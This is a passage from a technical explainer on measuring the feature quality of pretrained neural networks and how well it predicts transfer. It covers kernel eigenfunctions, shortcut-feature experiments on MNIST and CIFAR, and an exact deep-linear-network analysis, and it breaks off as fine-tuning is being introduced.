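# Feature quality of pretrained networks as a predictor of transfer performance

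## What feature quality means and how it is measured

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and then reusing it on another. The first stage, called pretraining, usually runs on a large, general dataset. It produces a network whose inner layers turn raw inputs, such as pixels or words, into numbers that are useful for other tasks too. Anyone reusing a pretrained network has many to choose from, and would like to predict which will do well on the new task before using the computing time to find out. One candidate predictor is *feature quality*, which is roughly how much of the new task the network's few strongest internal signals can already express. The measure comes from the theory of kernel regression, where it explains much of how fast a model learns, but it has been less consistent at predicting how well real pretrained networks transfer.

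### Frozen transfer and fine-tuning

Suppose a tomato grower has 500 photographs of leaves, each labeled healthy or diseased, and wants software that classifies new ones. Five hundred images are far too few to train a good image network from scratch, so the grower downloads ResNet-18, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The last layer of ResNet-18, called the *linear head*, takes 512 numbers and computes 1,000 weighted sums of them, one score per category. All the layers before it make up the *feature map*, written Φ, which turns a photograph into those 512 numbers (the activations of the penultimate layer). The grower needs only two categories, so they replace the head with a new one that has two outputs.

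In *frozen transfer*, the grower leaves the feature map unchanged and trains only the new head, about a thousand weights. Researchers also call this a *linear probe*, mostly when they use it to find out what a network's activations contain. In *fine-tuning*, the grower starts from the pretrained values and trains all the weights, about eleven million, on the leaf photographs. Frozen transfer takes little compute and is hard to get wrong, but it can never do better than the best weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Fine-tuning can build signals that the pretrained network lacks, but it can also destroy good ones.

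### What counts as a feature

It is tempting to call each of the 512 activations a feature. The trouble is that one can rotate the activations, rotate the head's weights to match, and end up with a network that computes exactly the same function although every single activation has changed. Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by working with the *feature kernel*, $K(x,x') = \Phi(x)^T\Phi(x')$. It measures how similar two inputs are once the feature map has processed them, and no rotation alters it. If $q$ is the distribution that the inputs come from, the kernel defines an operator on functions, and that operator has eigenfunctions $e_j$ and eigenvalues $\rho_j$:

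$$T[f](x') = \int K(x,x')\,f(x)\,q(x)\,dx, \qquad T[e_j] = \rho_j\,e_j .$$

From here on, *features* means these eigenfunctions, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue. A network with $p$ activations in its penultimate layer has at most $p$ features.

Each feature is a weighted sum of the activations. The first feature, $e_1$, is the sum with the largest average square over the data among those whose weight vector has length 1, rescaled so that its average square is 1. Its eigenvalue $\rho_1$ is the average square before rescaling. Two functions $f$ and $g$ are orthogonal when $\langle f|g\rangle$, the average of $f(x)g(x)$ over the data, is zero. Each later feature is defined in the same way, but only among sums orthogonal to all earlier features. A feature is therefore strong if the activations are large in its direction across the inputs, and weak if they are small.

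Now the task comes in. A classification task with $C$ classes has $C$ *target functions*, where $f_i(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. Every function that one can build as a weighted sum of them belongs to their span, a space of $C$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that space. For a single feature, $\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle$ is the fraction of the feature that lies inside the target space, from 0 (the feature has nothing to do with the classes) to 1 (it depends on the class and on nothing else). *Feature quality* adds this up over the $k$ strongest features:

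$$\Pi^*(k) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j\le k}\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle .$$

This measure runs from 0 to 1 and never decreases as $k$ grows. It cannot reach 1 before $k = C$, because at least $C$ features are needed to span a $C$-dimensional space. For a good feature map, it gets close to 1 within the first few features. For a mediocre one, it climbs slowly, and for a poor one, it stays below 1 even when $k = p$.

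When classes are balanced, the smallest mean squared error that any linear head can reach on the frozen features, summed over its $C$ outputs, is exactly $1 - \Pi^*(p)$. A low $\Pi^*(p)$ does not necessarily mean low accuracy, because a classifier is right whenever the correct output is the largest, even if that output is small.

Nam and colleagues found that the strongest feature of nearly every network they examined was close to a constant function, which has the same value for all inputs. A constant function lies in the target space of any classification task because the class indicators add up to 1, so it contributes $1/C$ to the quality. On a ten-class task, quality therefore starts at about 0.10 even if the network can't distinguish between any inputs.

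The same sum can be computed with the trained network's own output function in place of the true one. The result is called *utilization*, the share of the network's learned function that its top $k$ features express. Utilization always reaches 1 when all the features are included, because the head can only combine the features it has, but quality can stay below 1. Nam and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network, with 512 activations in its last hidden layer, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The ten strongest features had a quality below 0.25 and all 512 together stayed below 0.5, so the network was making full use of features that could express less than half of the true function.

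Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Nam and colleagues use the terms cumulative quality and cumulative utility, while kernel theorists use cumulative power or task-model alignment. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) use "feature quality" for something else, the amount by which a trained network's test error is lower than that of a fixed kernel representing the same network at the start of training. Computing this quantity requires a trained model and its test score, so it is poorly suited to prediction. The idea behind $\Pi^*$ is older than any of these terms. *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) describes a method, introduced by Montavon and colleagues in 2011, for judging a layer by whether the task lies within the leading principal components of its kernel.

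### Measuring it

The true distribution $q$ is unknown, so in practice we estimate everything from samples. The procedure below is essentially that of Nam and colleagues.

1. Collect $n$ inputs from the task of interest, with $n$ larger than $p$, and run them through the feature map. This gives a table $F$ with $p$ rows and $n$ columns. It takes no labels.
2. Compute the $p \times p$ matrix $FF^T/n$. This is the covariance of the activations, except that one does not subtract the mean (subtracting it would throw away the constant feature). Diagonalize it to get eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $\rho_j$, largest first.
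3. Form the features $e_j(x) = u_j^T\Phi(x)/\sqrt{\rho_j}$. The formula works for any input, including ones outside the original sample.
4. Take a second, held-out set of inputs with labels, and evaluate the features there. Make them orthonormal on this set, working from the strongest to the weakest.
5. For every feature and every class, average $e_j(x)f_i(x)$ over the held-out set and square the result. With balanced classes, $\Pi^*(k)$ is simply the sum of these squares over all classes and the first $k$ features. With unbalanced classes, divide each square by the frequency of its class, add up, and divide the total by $C$.

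The labels have to come from held-out data because a network can memorize its training set. It would then output the correct labels for those examples even if it did poorly on new data, and overlaps measured on them would overstate the quality of its features.

The fourth step is needed because the estimates of the weak features are bad. Nam and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with known eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, using 10,000 samples of 1,000 Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues. The procedure recovered almost all the eigenvalues accurately, but it recovered individual eigenfunctions well only when their eigenvalues were large compared with the median. It estimated the space spanned by the first $k$ features more accurately than the individual features, which is a good reason to report a cumulative quantity. On a real ResNet-18, the estimated quality rose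 above 1, its maximum possible value, when they skipped the orthogonalization.

Measuring a very wide layer with a small test set causes a different problem. If there are as many features as held-out examples, the features can reproduce any labels on those examples, even random ones, and $\Pi^*$ is 1 regardless of feature quality. Nam and colleagues saw this with 10,000 test images in layers of 10,000 or more activations. The penultimate layer is usually narrow enough to avoid the problem. A linear head also reads it directly, which makes its overlap with the labels meaningful, whereas the signal in earlier layers still has to pass through nonlinear steps. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) found in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that representations align more closely with the target in deeper layers, on both training and test data.

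### Two networks with four features

The order of the features matters even if the head can use all of them. Suppose networks A and B each have four features, with the same eigenvalues, and the task has a single target function. The squared overlaps of A's features with the target are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, from the strongest feature to the weakest. B has the same overlaps in reverse order.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
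|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue (both networks) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A: squared overlap | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A: $\Pi^*(k)$ | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B: squared overlap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B: $\Pi^*(k)$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Share of the coefficient learned from 10 examples | 97% | 77% | 25% | 3% |

Both networks can express the target perfectly using all four features, so a linear head on either would make no errors given unlimited labels. With ten labels, their errors differ greatly, because regression on fixed features learns the strong features first.

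Under gradient descent on squared error, the head's coefficient on feature $j$ approaches its correct value as $1 - e^{-\eta\rho_j t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. With these eigenvalues, the fourth feature takes a thousand times as long to learn as the first. Features with smaller eigenvalues also need more examples. The usual way to fit a head is ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Using one unit of feature $j$ requires a weight vector of length $1/\sqrt{\rho_j}$, which is 1 for the first feature and about 32 for the fourth. The penalty keeps such large weights down until there is enough data to outweigh it.

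Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out by how much. With $P$ training examples, regression recovers on average the fraction $P\rho_j/(P\rho_j + \kappa)$ of the correct coefficient, where $\kappa$ is a number that falls towards the ridge penalty as the data grow. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold it at 0.3. Ten examples then give the last row of the table. Network A misses 3% of the coefficient on its best feature and 97% on its worst, but the worst carries only a twentieth of the target. Squaring what is missing and weighting by the overlaps, A's remaining error is 9% of the target's total power, and B's is 77%. B would need about 560 examples to get down to where A is after ten. (These figures leave out the scatter from one random training set to the next, which the full risk formula for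 regression on fixed features includes.)

Canatar and colleagues proved that, for a given kernel and noise-free labels, a target whose cumulative power is higher at every $k$ has a lower normalized error at every sample size. $\Pi^*(k)$ at small $k$ is therefore roughly related to error with few labeled examples, and at large $k$ to error with many. *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* makes the same connection, using a handful of kernel components to represent the case where a model must generalize from very few labels.

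The theorem does not apply to choosing between pretrained networks, because it compares targets under one kernel, whereas the choice is between kernels with different eigenvalues on one target. According to Canatar and colleagues, the eigenvalues, the cumulative power and the noise determine the normalized error, and $\Pi^*$ measures only the cumulative power. The kernels in *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) share the same eigenfunctions and differ only in their eigenvalues, so their cumulative power curves coincide and $\Pi^*$ cannot rank them. Ranking is also difficult when the curves cross, because a network that leads at $k = 5$ and trails at $k = 200$ may be the better choice for 50 labels and the worse one for 50,000.

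With enough labels, A and B in the example get the same probe accuracy, so a successful linear probe does not show that the target lies in the representation's dominant directions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this point more generally, noting that a wide enough layer of random features lets a linear probe decode almost any smooth target. It recommends that researchers report, along with probe accuracy, where in the spectrum the relevant variance lies.

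### Quality for which task?

Feature quality is defined relative to a target, so the same feature map can be better for one task than for another. Canatar and colleagues showed this on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They used the same kernel, which describes an extremely wide two-layer network, to tell 0s from 1s and to tell 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly identical on the two sets of images, but cumulative power rose faster for 0 against 1, and the error on that task fell faster as the number of examples grew.

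Transfer involves two tasks: the source task, on which the network was pretrained, and the target task, for which someone wants to reuse it. *Source quality* is feature quality measured against the source task's labels, and *target quality* is feature quality measured against the target task's labels. People reusing a network care about target quality, but pretrained models are normally released with their accuracy on the source task.

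Source quality and target quality can differ widely. Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into animals and vehicles so well that it retains only two features, a constant and one that separates the two groups. Its source quality is 1. If it is then used, frozen, on equal numbers of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, both features lie inside the new target space, but that space has four dimensions, so the target quality is 2/4 = 0.5. The best possible head classifies half the photographs correctly, because it has to guess within each pair. In the opposite direction, a network that has reduced its inputs to the four classes can separate animals from vehicles perfectly, with a target quality of 1 at $k = 4$.

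Transfer changes the inputs as well as the labels. Nam and colleagues point out that it carries over the feature map but not the features, because the eigenfunctions depend on the data distribution $q$. The same ResNet-18 has different features on holiday photos and on close-ups of leaves. A direction that is strong on ImageNet can be very weak on the leaves, so one has to repeat the measurement on downstream inputs.

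Nam and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three versions of ResNet-18, one pretrained on ImageNet, one pretrained on MNIST and one not pretrained. With frozen features, the ImageNet network had the highest target quality and test accuracy, followed by the untrained network and then the MNIST network, so features learned from handwritten digits were worse for photographs than random ones. In all three cases $\Pi^*(p)$ stayed below 0.25, and the constant would contribute about 0.10 of that. When they fine-tuned the networks instead, higher initial feature quality still went with higher final quality and test accuracy. This is weak evidence for a predictor, because it covers only three networks on one dataset, and an ImageNet model is easy to distinguish from a digit classifier. Nam and colleagues also warn that the link between initial features and fine-tuned performance will depend on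 the learning rate and other training settings.

Measuring target quality also requires labels from the downstream task, so people often use a cheaper or quicker proxy. The most common proxy is source accuracy. Transferability scores are another, designed to rank pretrained models without fine-tuning any of them.

### Rich and lazy training

How a network came by its features bears on how much they owe to the data. In *lazy training* the weights move so little that the network behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

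$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta-\theta_0)^T\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

In *lazy training*, the gradients at the starting point act as fixed features and training only finds coefficients for them, so the regression theory above applies. Networks approach this state as they get wider under certain choices of scaling, or when their output is multiplied by a large constant and the loss is adjusted to match. In *rich training*, the features themselves change substantially. Nam and colleagues show this in a four-layer network learning a step function of one variable. At the start, the network needed about 20 of its features for a close fit. By the end of training, its strongest feature was very close to the step function, and the fit relied almost entirely on that feature.

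Real networks mostly fall between the lazy and rich regimes. Nam and colleagues multiplied the output of a small MNIST network by 100, which in theory should put it well into the lazy regime, and still saw the features change. The network effectively used 19 of its 256 features, compared with 72 when they froze the feature map. Rich training also does not necessarily produce good features. Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how far the representation moves, from whether the movement helps on new data. Experiments with shuffled labels show that the first does not guarantee the second.

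### Neural collapse

Rich training of a classifier, if continued long enough, tends towards a state that Papyan, Han and Donoho named *neural collapse* in 2020. Nam and colleagues describe its four parts. The activations of all training inputs in a class shrink to a single point. These class points spread out evenly, as far apart as possible, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle. The head's weights line up with the class points. The network then classifies an input by finding the nearest class point. In terms of eigenfunctions, the network keeps exactly $C$ features, a constant and $C-1$ others of equal strength, and the remaining eigenvalues fall towards zero. Papyan and colleagues found this in networks trained long past zero training error. Nam and colleagues saw something close to it in a ResNet-18 after only five passes through CIFAR-10.

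Collapse leaves a classifier's features with only the information the source task needs, which can hurt transfer. The network that kept only the distinction between animals and vehicles has collapsed. It maps every cat and dog in its training set to the same point, so no head on the frozen features can separate them. The harm in practice depends on how completely new inputs collapse too, because the definition covers only the training set and new photographs can still land some distance from their class point.

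## Networks that learn a few useless features: encoded and shuffled labels

A classifier close to neural collapse relies on about as many features as it has classes, but having so few features doesn't show that they are good. Rich training favors any small set of features that fits the training labels. If something in the training data fits those labels but is uninformative on other data, the network can end up with a few strong but useless features.

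### Ten pixels that give away the answer

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, built a dataset where this happens. They overwrote the first ten of the 784 pixels in every MNIST image with a code for a digit. The code gives the correct digit in the 60,000 training images and a random one in the test images. A network can therefore fit the training labels from either the code or the handwriting, but only the handwriting helps at test time.

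They trained a four-layer fully connected network on these images in two ways. With all layers trained, it classified every training image correctly but only 10.0% of the test images. With the first three layers left at their random starting values and only the last layer trained on their features, it classified 98.7% of the training images and 74.4% of the test images correctly.

A network that reads only the code would score 10%, because a random code matches the digit one time in ten. The measured features fit this explanation. The fully trained network's output depended only on its ten strongest features, which were irrelevant to the digits in the test images, while the other network's output drew on all its features.

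Feature quality shows the failure clearly when it is computed on the test images. An idealized network that reads only the code has a constant and nine functions of the code as its ten features. On the training images, the code always matches the digit, and $\Pi^*(10)$ is 1, the best possible value. On the test images, the code is independent of the digit, so the nine functions have no overlap with the classes, and $\Pi^*(10)$ is 0.10, all of it from the constant.

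*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a partial explanation, in a much simpler case, of why full training doesn't pick up the handwriting as well. The true label there is the exclusive-or of two inputs (whether they differ), and the data also contain a simpler, linear cue that merely correlates with the label. When stochastic gradient descent trains a two-layer network on these data, the cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. This matters for Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular remedy that retrains only the last layer, because it assumes that the network learned both signals and merely relies on the wrong one. If training has suppressed the true signal, a new last layer has little of it to use.

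### A measure of richness that ignores the labels

To study rich training separately from accuracy, Nam and colleagues needed a measure of richness that does not depend on accuracy. Theirs compares the operator $T$, defined earlier from the feature kernel, with what $T$ would be if the network kept only the features its output needs. Call the network's output functions $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_C$, and let $\hat P$ be the projection onto their span. The *minimum projection operator* acts on any function $u$ of the input as

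$$T_{MP}[u] = a_1\,\langle 1|u\rangle\, 1 + a_2\,\hat P[u],$$

where $1$ is the constant function and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any positive numbers. If $T$ has this form, the features span exactly the same space as the outputs (with a constant added if the outputs lack one), and all the non-constant features are equally strong. The richness measure is the distance from that ideal:

$$D_{LR} = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(T, T_{MP}), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(c(A)\,c(B)\big)}{\|c(A)\|_F\,\|c(B)\|_F}.$$

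CKA (centered kernel alignment) is a standard similarity score between 0 and 1. The operation $c(\cdot)$ removes the constant function from an operator, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Centering and dividing by the norms make the choice of $a_1$ and $a_2$ irrelevant. A $D_{LR}$ of 0 means training is as rich as possible, and values near 1 mean it is lazy.

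Suppose a ten-class network has nine equally strong non-constant features, and its outputs span the same space as these features and the constant. Then $D_{LR}$ is 0. If the network has 81 equally strong non-constant features and its outputs still occupy only nine of those dimensions, CKA is $9/(3 \times 9) = 1/3$ and $D_{LR}$ is 0.67. On the encoded MNIST images, $D_{LR}$ was 0.0087 for the fully trained network and 0.63 for the network with only its last layer trained.

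Because the formula uses the network's own outputs and no true labels, it measures richness alone and does not show whether the features are right. It takes little compute, since it needs only the activations before and after the last layer.

| Network and data | Training | Test accuracy | $D_{LR}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, encoded MNIST | all layers | 10.0% | 0.0087 |
| | last layer only | 74.4% | 0.63 |
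| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | true labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| | 10% of labels shuffled | 66.1% | 0.042 |
| | all labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional network, ordinary MNIST | all layers | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| | last layer only | 96.8% | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | without batch normalization | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| | with batch normalization | 72.0% | 0.073 |

Every network in the table fitted at least 98.7% of its training labels. For the ResNet-18 with fully shuffled labels, that meant memorizing them, since there was no rule to learn. It still ended up with ten significant features, and its $D_{LR}$ differs from that of the network with true labels by less than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.004 for each). What differed was the quality of the ten features. (The appendix gives the training set for this experiment as 10,000 images, which seems too few for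 95.0%, so one of those two numbers may be off. The comparison of richness doesn't depend on it.)

VGG-16, an older convolutional network, shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Without batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each training batch to a standard mean and spread, the eigenvalues decayed slowly and the output drew on far more than 100 of the 4,096 features. With it, 100 features stood out, one per class, and test accuracy more than tripled. Similarly, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 at three learning rates was most accurate at the rate that gave the lowest $D_{LR}$.

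CIFAR-100 has correct labels, and its test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a small set of features that fits the training data will mostly fit the test data too. Under those conditions, richer training goes with higher accuracy. But $D_{LR}$ does not show whether those conditions hold, because a value of about 0.03 can occur with a test accuracy of 95% or 9.5%. The ordinary MNIST rows also show that good accuracy doesn't require rich training, at least on an easy task.

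### The gap between a network and its tangent kernel

Göring and colleagues put a similar question to the wider theory of feature learning, using a different yardstick for usefulness. Lazy training amounts to regression with the *tangent kernel*, $K_{NT}(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, computed at the network's starting weights. With training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, that regression predicts $\mu_{NT}(x) = K_{NT}(x,X)\,K_{NT}(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$. Their *feature learning gap* at $m$ training examples is the difference in test error $\mathcal{E}$ between this predictor and the trained network $f_\theta$:

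$$\Delta_{NT}(m) = \mathcal{E}(\mu_{NT};m) - \mathcal{E}(f_\theta;m).$$

They call this "feature quality". It is positive when training gives the network something useful that its initial gradients lacked. Its size depends heavily on the task. On staircase functions, which are sums such as $z_7 + z_2z_7 + z_0z_2z_7$ where longer products build on shorter ones, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than its kernel's with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples.

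They then trained identical networks on true and on shuffled labels. Features learned from shuffled labels don't help on new data, so any measure that tracks the gap should differ clearly between the two networks. They tried measures from three families of theory.

The most common measure is how far the tangent kernel moves during training, computed as 1 minus the CKA between the first and last kernels. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as far with either set of labels. The measure looked promising for a fully connected network on a staircase function, because beyond about 3,000 examples the kernel moved more with true labels. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error. The distance between kernels depends on the scale of the output, and it doesn't show whether the kernel moved towards the target function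 or away from it. A network can also generalize well with little movement if its starting kernel already suits the task.

Utilization fails for the same reason as $D_{LR}$. Göring and colleagues counted how many features the network needed to express 95% of its own output, and the count did not distinguish real labels from false ones. (One of their captions calls this count the quality $\Pi^*$, which is easy to misread.) When they repeated the calculation with the true target function in place of the network's output, the result closely tracked test error as the training set grew. This modified version is essentially $\Pi^*$, so we would expect the agreement on the task the network was trained for.

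*Feature dimensionality* comes from work on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions. If $W_i$ is the weight vector for input feature $i$ and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is $\|W_i\|^2/\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2$. This is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and near 0 for one that the layer has not learned or has packed in with many others. A sensible pattern is one where most inputs have a dimensionality near 0 and a few important ones have a higher value. In networks trained on 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the first layer had this pattern only with true labels. The final layer had it only with shuffled labels, even though that network's test loss was 6.4, against 0.0000002 for the network trained on true labels. Output scaling also shifts these distributions,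 and on a real task nobody knows in advance which inputs should have high dimensionality.

### How much feature learning is best

Even with correct labels, stronger feature learning does not always help. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, multiplied the outputs of VGG-19 and three ResNets by a constant $c$ and divided the learning rate by $c$, so that a smaller $c$ means stronger feature learning. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to at least 99% training accuracy, and an intermediate $c$ gave the best test accuracy in every case. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, the usual setting of $c = 1$ reached 53.57% at its best learning rate, while $c = 1/16$ reached 59.76%.

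Their explanation comes from a two-layer network that separates two noisy clusters of points. The starting weights have scale $\alpha$, and a small $\alpha$ means strong feature learning. Early in training, the neurons turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, and the smaller $\alpha$ is, the closer they get. After that their direction barely changes. The final predictor $\hat w_\alpha$ therefore lies in a cone $H(\alpha)$ around the sample average, and its error in excess of the best possible error $\mathcal{E}^*$ splits in two:

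$$\mathcal{E}(\hat w_\alpha) - \mathcal{E}^* = \Big[\inf_{v\in H(\alpha)}\mathcal{E}(v) - \mathcal{E}^*\Big] + \Big[\mathcal{E}(\hat w_\alpha) - \inf_{v\in H(\alpha)}\mathcal{E}(v)\Big].$$

The first bracket is *over-alignment*. Because the sample is finite, its average differs from the true class direction by some angle, and a very narrow cone around the average excludes the true direction. The second is *over-fitting*, which grows with $\alpha$ because a wide cone contains many bad directions as well as the true one. With abundant data, the sample average converges to the true direction, over-alignment disappears, and the strongest feature learning is best.

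The theory makes strong assumptions about the training data. The experiments used plain gradient descent without data augmentation, so their accuracies are well below the 78.3% that Nam and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with augmentation. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) reported a conflicting result in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, where stronger feature learning always lowered a ResNet's test error on a single fixed task. They may not have made feature learning strong enough to see performance fall.

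When the CIFAR-10 classes arrived in sequence as separate tasks, Graldi and colleagues did find an optimal strength of feature learning, at about a tenth of their maximum. Above it, the network rapidly forgot earlier tasks. The less similar the tasks were, the more the best performance depended on staying close to the lazy regime.

### What this means for transfer

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, ran the version of this experiment closest to frozen transfer. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing richness, then fitted a linear head for CIFAR-100 on the frozen features. CIFAR-10 accuracy kept improving as richness increased, but CIFAR-100 accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply once training was very rich. The labels were unaltered, and neither a low $D_{LR}$ nor a high source accuracy would have predicted the drop.

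Fine-tuning also depends on the layers before the penultimate one. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, pretrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and fine-tuned it on different CIFAR-10 images with real ones. In one setup, fine-tuning was faster than training from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to rule out a simple effect of weight size. The first layer had adapted to the statistics of small image patches, which don't depend on the labels. In another setup, with a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, fine-tuning was slower because the later layers had specialized. Final test accuracy was lower than with training from scratch in both setups, so transfer was negative in accuracy even where fine-tuning was faster.

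For frozen transfer, the quantity to compute is still $\Pi^*(k)$ on held-out examples with the downstream task's true labels, but encoded MNIST shows that those examples have to come from the setting where the network will be used. Images held back from the training set would carry correct codes, and the fully trained network would score close to 1 on them.

The tomato grower can hold out only some of the 500 photographs, which limits how many features they can judge. On $n$ held-out examples, $k$ features unrelated to the labels reach a quality of roughly $k/n$ by chance. With 200 held-out photographs, ten such features would score about 0.05 and a hundred about 0.5.

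## A linear network where transfer error can be computed exactly

It is hard to tell how tightly feature quality determines transfer error on photographs, because nobody knows the true target function or a network's exact features. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) works out the relationship for a linear network simple enough to solve by hand. In this network, feature quality on the target task almost exactly determines the error when the features are frozen. It predicts the error after fine-tuning much less well. The same network can have equal feature quality on two downstream tasks and end with errors of 0.14 on one and 1.94 on the other.

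### Two tasks at an angle

A *deep linear network* is a neural network without the nonlinear steps between layers. It takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and multiplies it by one weight matrix after another:

$$f(x) = x^T W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L .$$

The product of all the matrices is a single vector $\beta$, so the network computes $\beta\cdot x$ however many layers it has. Extra layers don't let it express more functions, but they change how it learns. Gradient descent adjusts all the matrices together, and the hidden layers can undergo rich training, as in an ordinary network.

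The source task is to predict $\beta_s\cdot x$ and the downstream task is to predict $\beta_t\cdot x$. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle $\theta$ between them measures how related the tasks are. At $\cos\theta = 1$ the tasks are identical, at 0 they are unrelated, and at $-1$ the downstream target is the source target with its sign reversed. In both tasks the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Pretraining has unlimited source data, but the downstream task has only $n$ examples, or $\gamma = n/d$ examples per input dimension.

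The error is the average squared difference between the learned function and the true one on new inputs. Here it equals $\|\beta_t - \hat\beta\|^2$, the squared distance between the two vectors. A model that always answers 0 has an error of 1, so a model with an error above 1 does worse than always answering 0.

### Why pretraining leaves one feature

Pretraining starts from very small random weights, which puts the network in the rich regime. If gradient descent takes tiny steps, the matrix $W_l^TW_l - W_{l+1}W_{l+1}^T$ keeps its starting value for every pair of neighboring layers. That value is close to zero when the weights start small, so the two terms have to stay almost equal throughout training. The last layer, $W_L$, has a single output and is therefore just one column of numbers, which means that $W_LW_L^T$ has rank one (its rows are all multiples of each other). The layer before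 it must then have rank one too, up to a tiny error, and the same argument carries back to the first layer. By the end of pretraining, the feature map is

$$\Phi(x) = (\beta_s\cdot x)\,v$$

for some vector $v$ of length 1. Every activation in the penultimate layer is a multiple of the correct source answer, and the network has thrown away everything else about the input.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that the features of a linear network with small starting weights turn towards the task early in training, before the loss has fallen noticeably. If $s$ is the size of the signal in the labels and $\sigma_0$ the scale of the starting weights, the turn takes a time of about $1/s$, while the loss starts to fall at around $\frac{1}{s}\log(s/\sigma_0^2)$. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, the loss takes about nine times as long to start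 falling as the features take to turn. They saw the same order of events in nonlinear networks whose inputs varied equally in all directions, as the Gaussian inputs here do, and a weaker version of the effect on other data.

The one remaining feature is $e_1(x) = \beta_s\cdot x$. Its overlap with the only target function, $\beta_t\cdot x$, is $\cos\theta$, so

$$\Pi^*(1) = \cos^2\theta ,$$

and there are no further features to add. Source quality is 1 whatever the angle, so source accuracy reveals nothing about the downstream task in this model. The constant function, which gave every ten-class network a free 0.10, plays no part because the targets average to zero.

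### Three ways to learn the downstream task

The yardstick is the same network trained from scratch, from small random weights, on the $n$ downstream examples alone. It converges to the shortest vector that fits those examples as well as possible, and its expected error when $n$ and $d$ are large is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{scratch}} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma) + \dfrac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1\\[2mm] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 .\end{cases}$$

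When $\gamma$ is below 1, the $n$ inputs span only $n$ of the $d$ dimensions and carry no information about $\beta_t$ in the others. On average, a fraction $\gamma$ of the squared length of $\beta_t$ lies in the dimensions they span, so a fraction $1-\gamma$ is missing. The other term comes from fitting the noise in the labels. It grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the network can only just fit every noisy label and doing so badly distorts its weights. As $\gamma$ rises above 1, the error falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*.

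Frozen transfer keeps $\Phi$ and trains a new head. Whatever the head, the result is a multiple of $\beta_s$, and the best multiple is $\cos\theta$ times $\beta_s$. The expected error is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{frozen}} = \sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2} .$$

The first term, $1-\Pi^*(1)$, is the part of the target orthogonal to the feature, and more data does not reduce it. The second term is the error from estimating one coefficient from $n$ examples, with this orthogonal part acting as extra noise. It is small because there is only one coefficient to estimate. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $d = 500$, the dimension in Tahir and colleagues' simulations, it adds less than 0.004 in every row of the table below.

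Fine-tuning starts from all the pretrained weights, including the old head, and trains them all:

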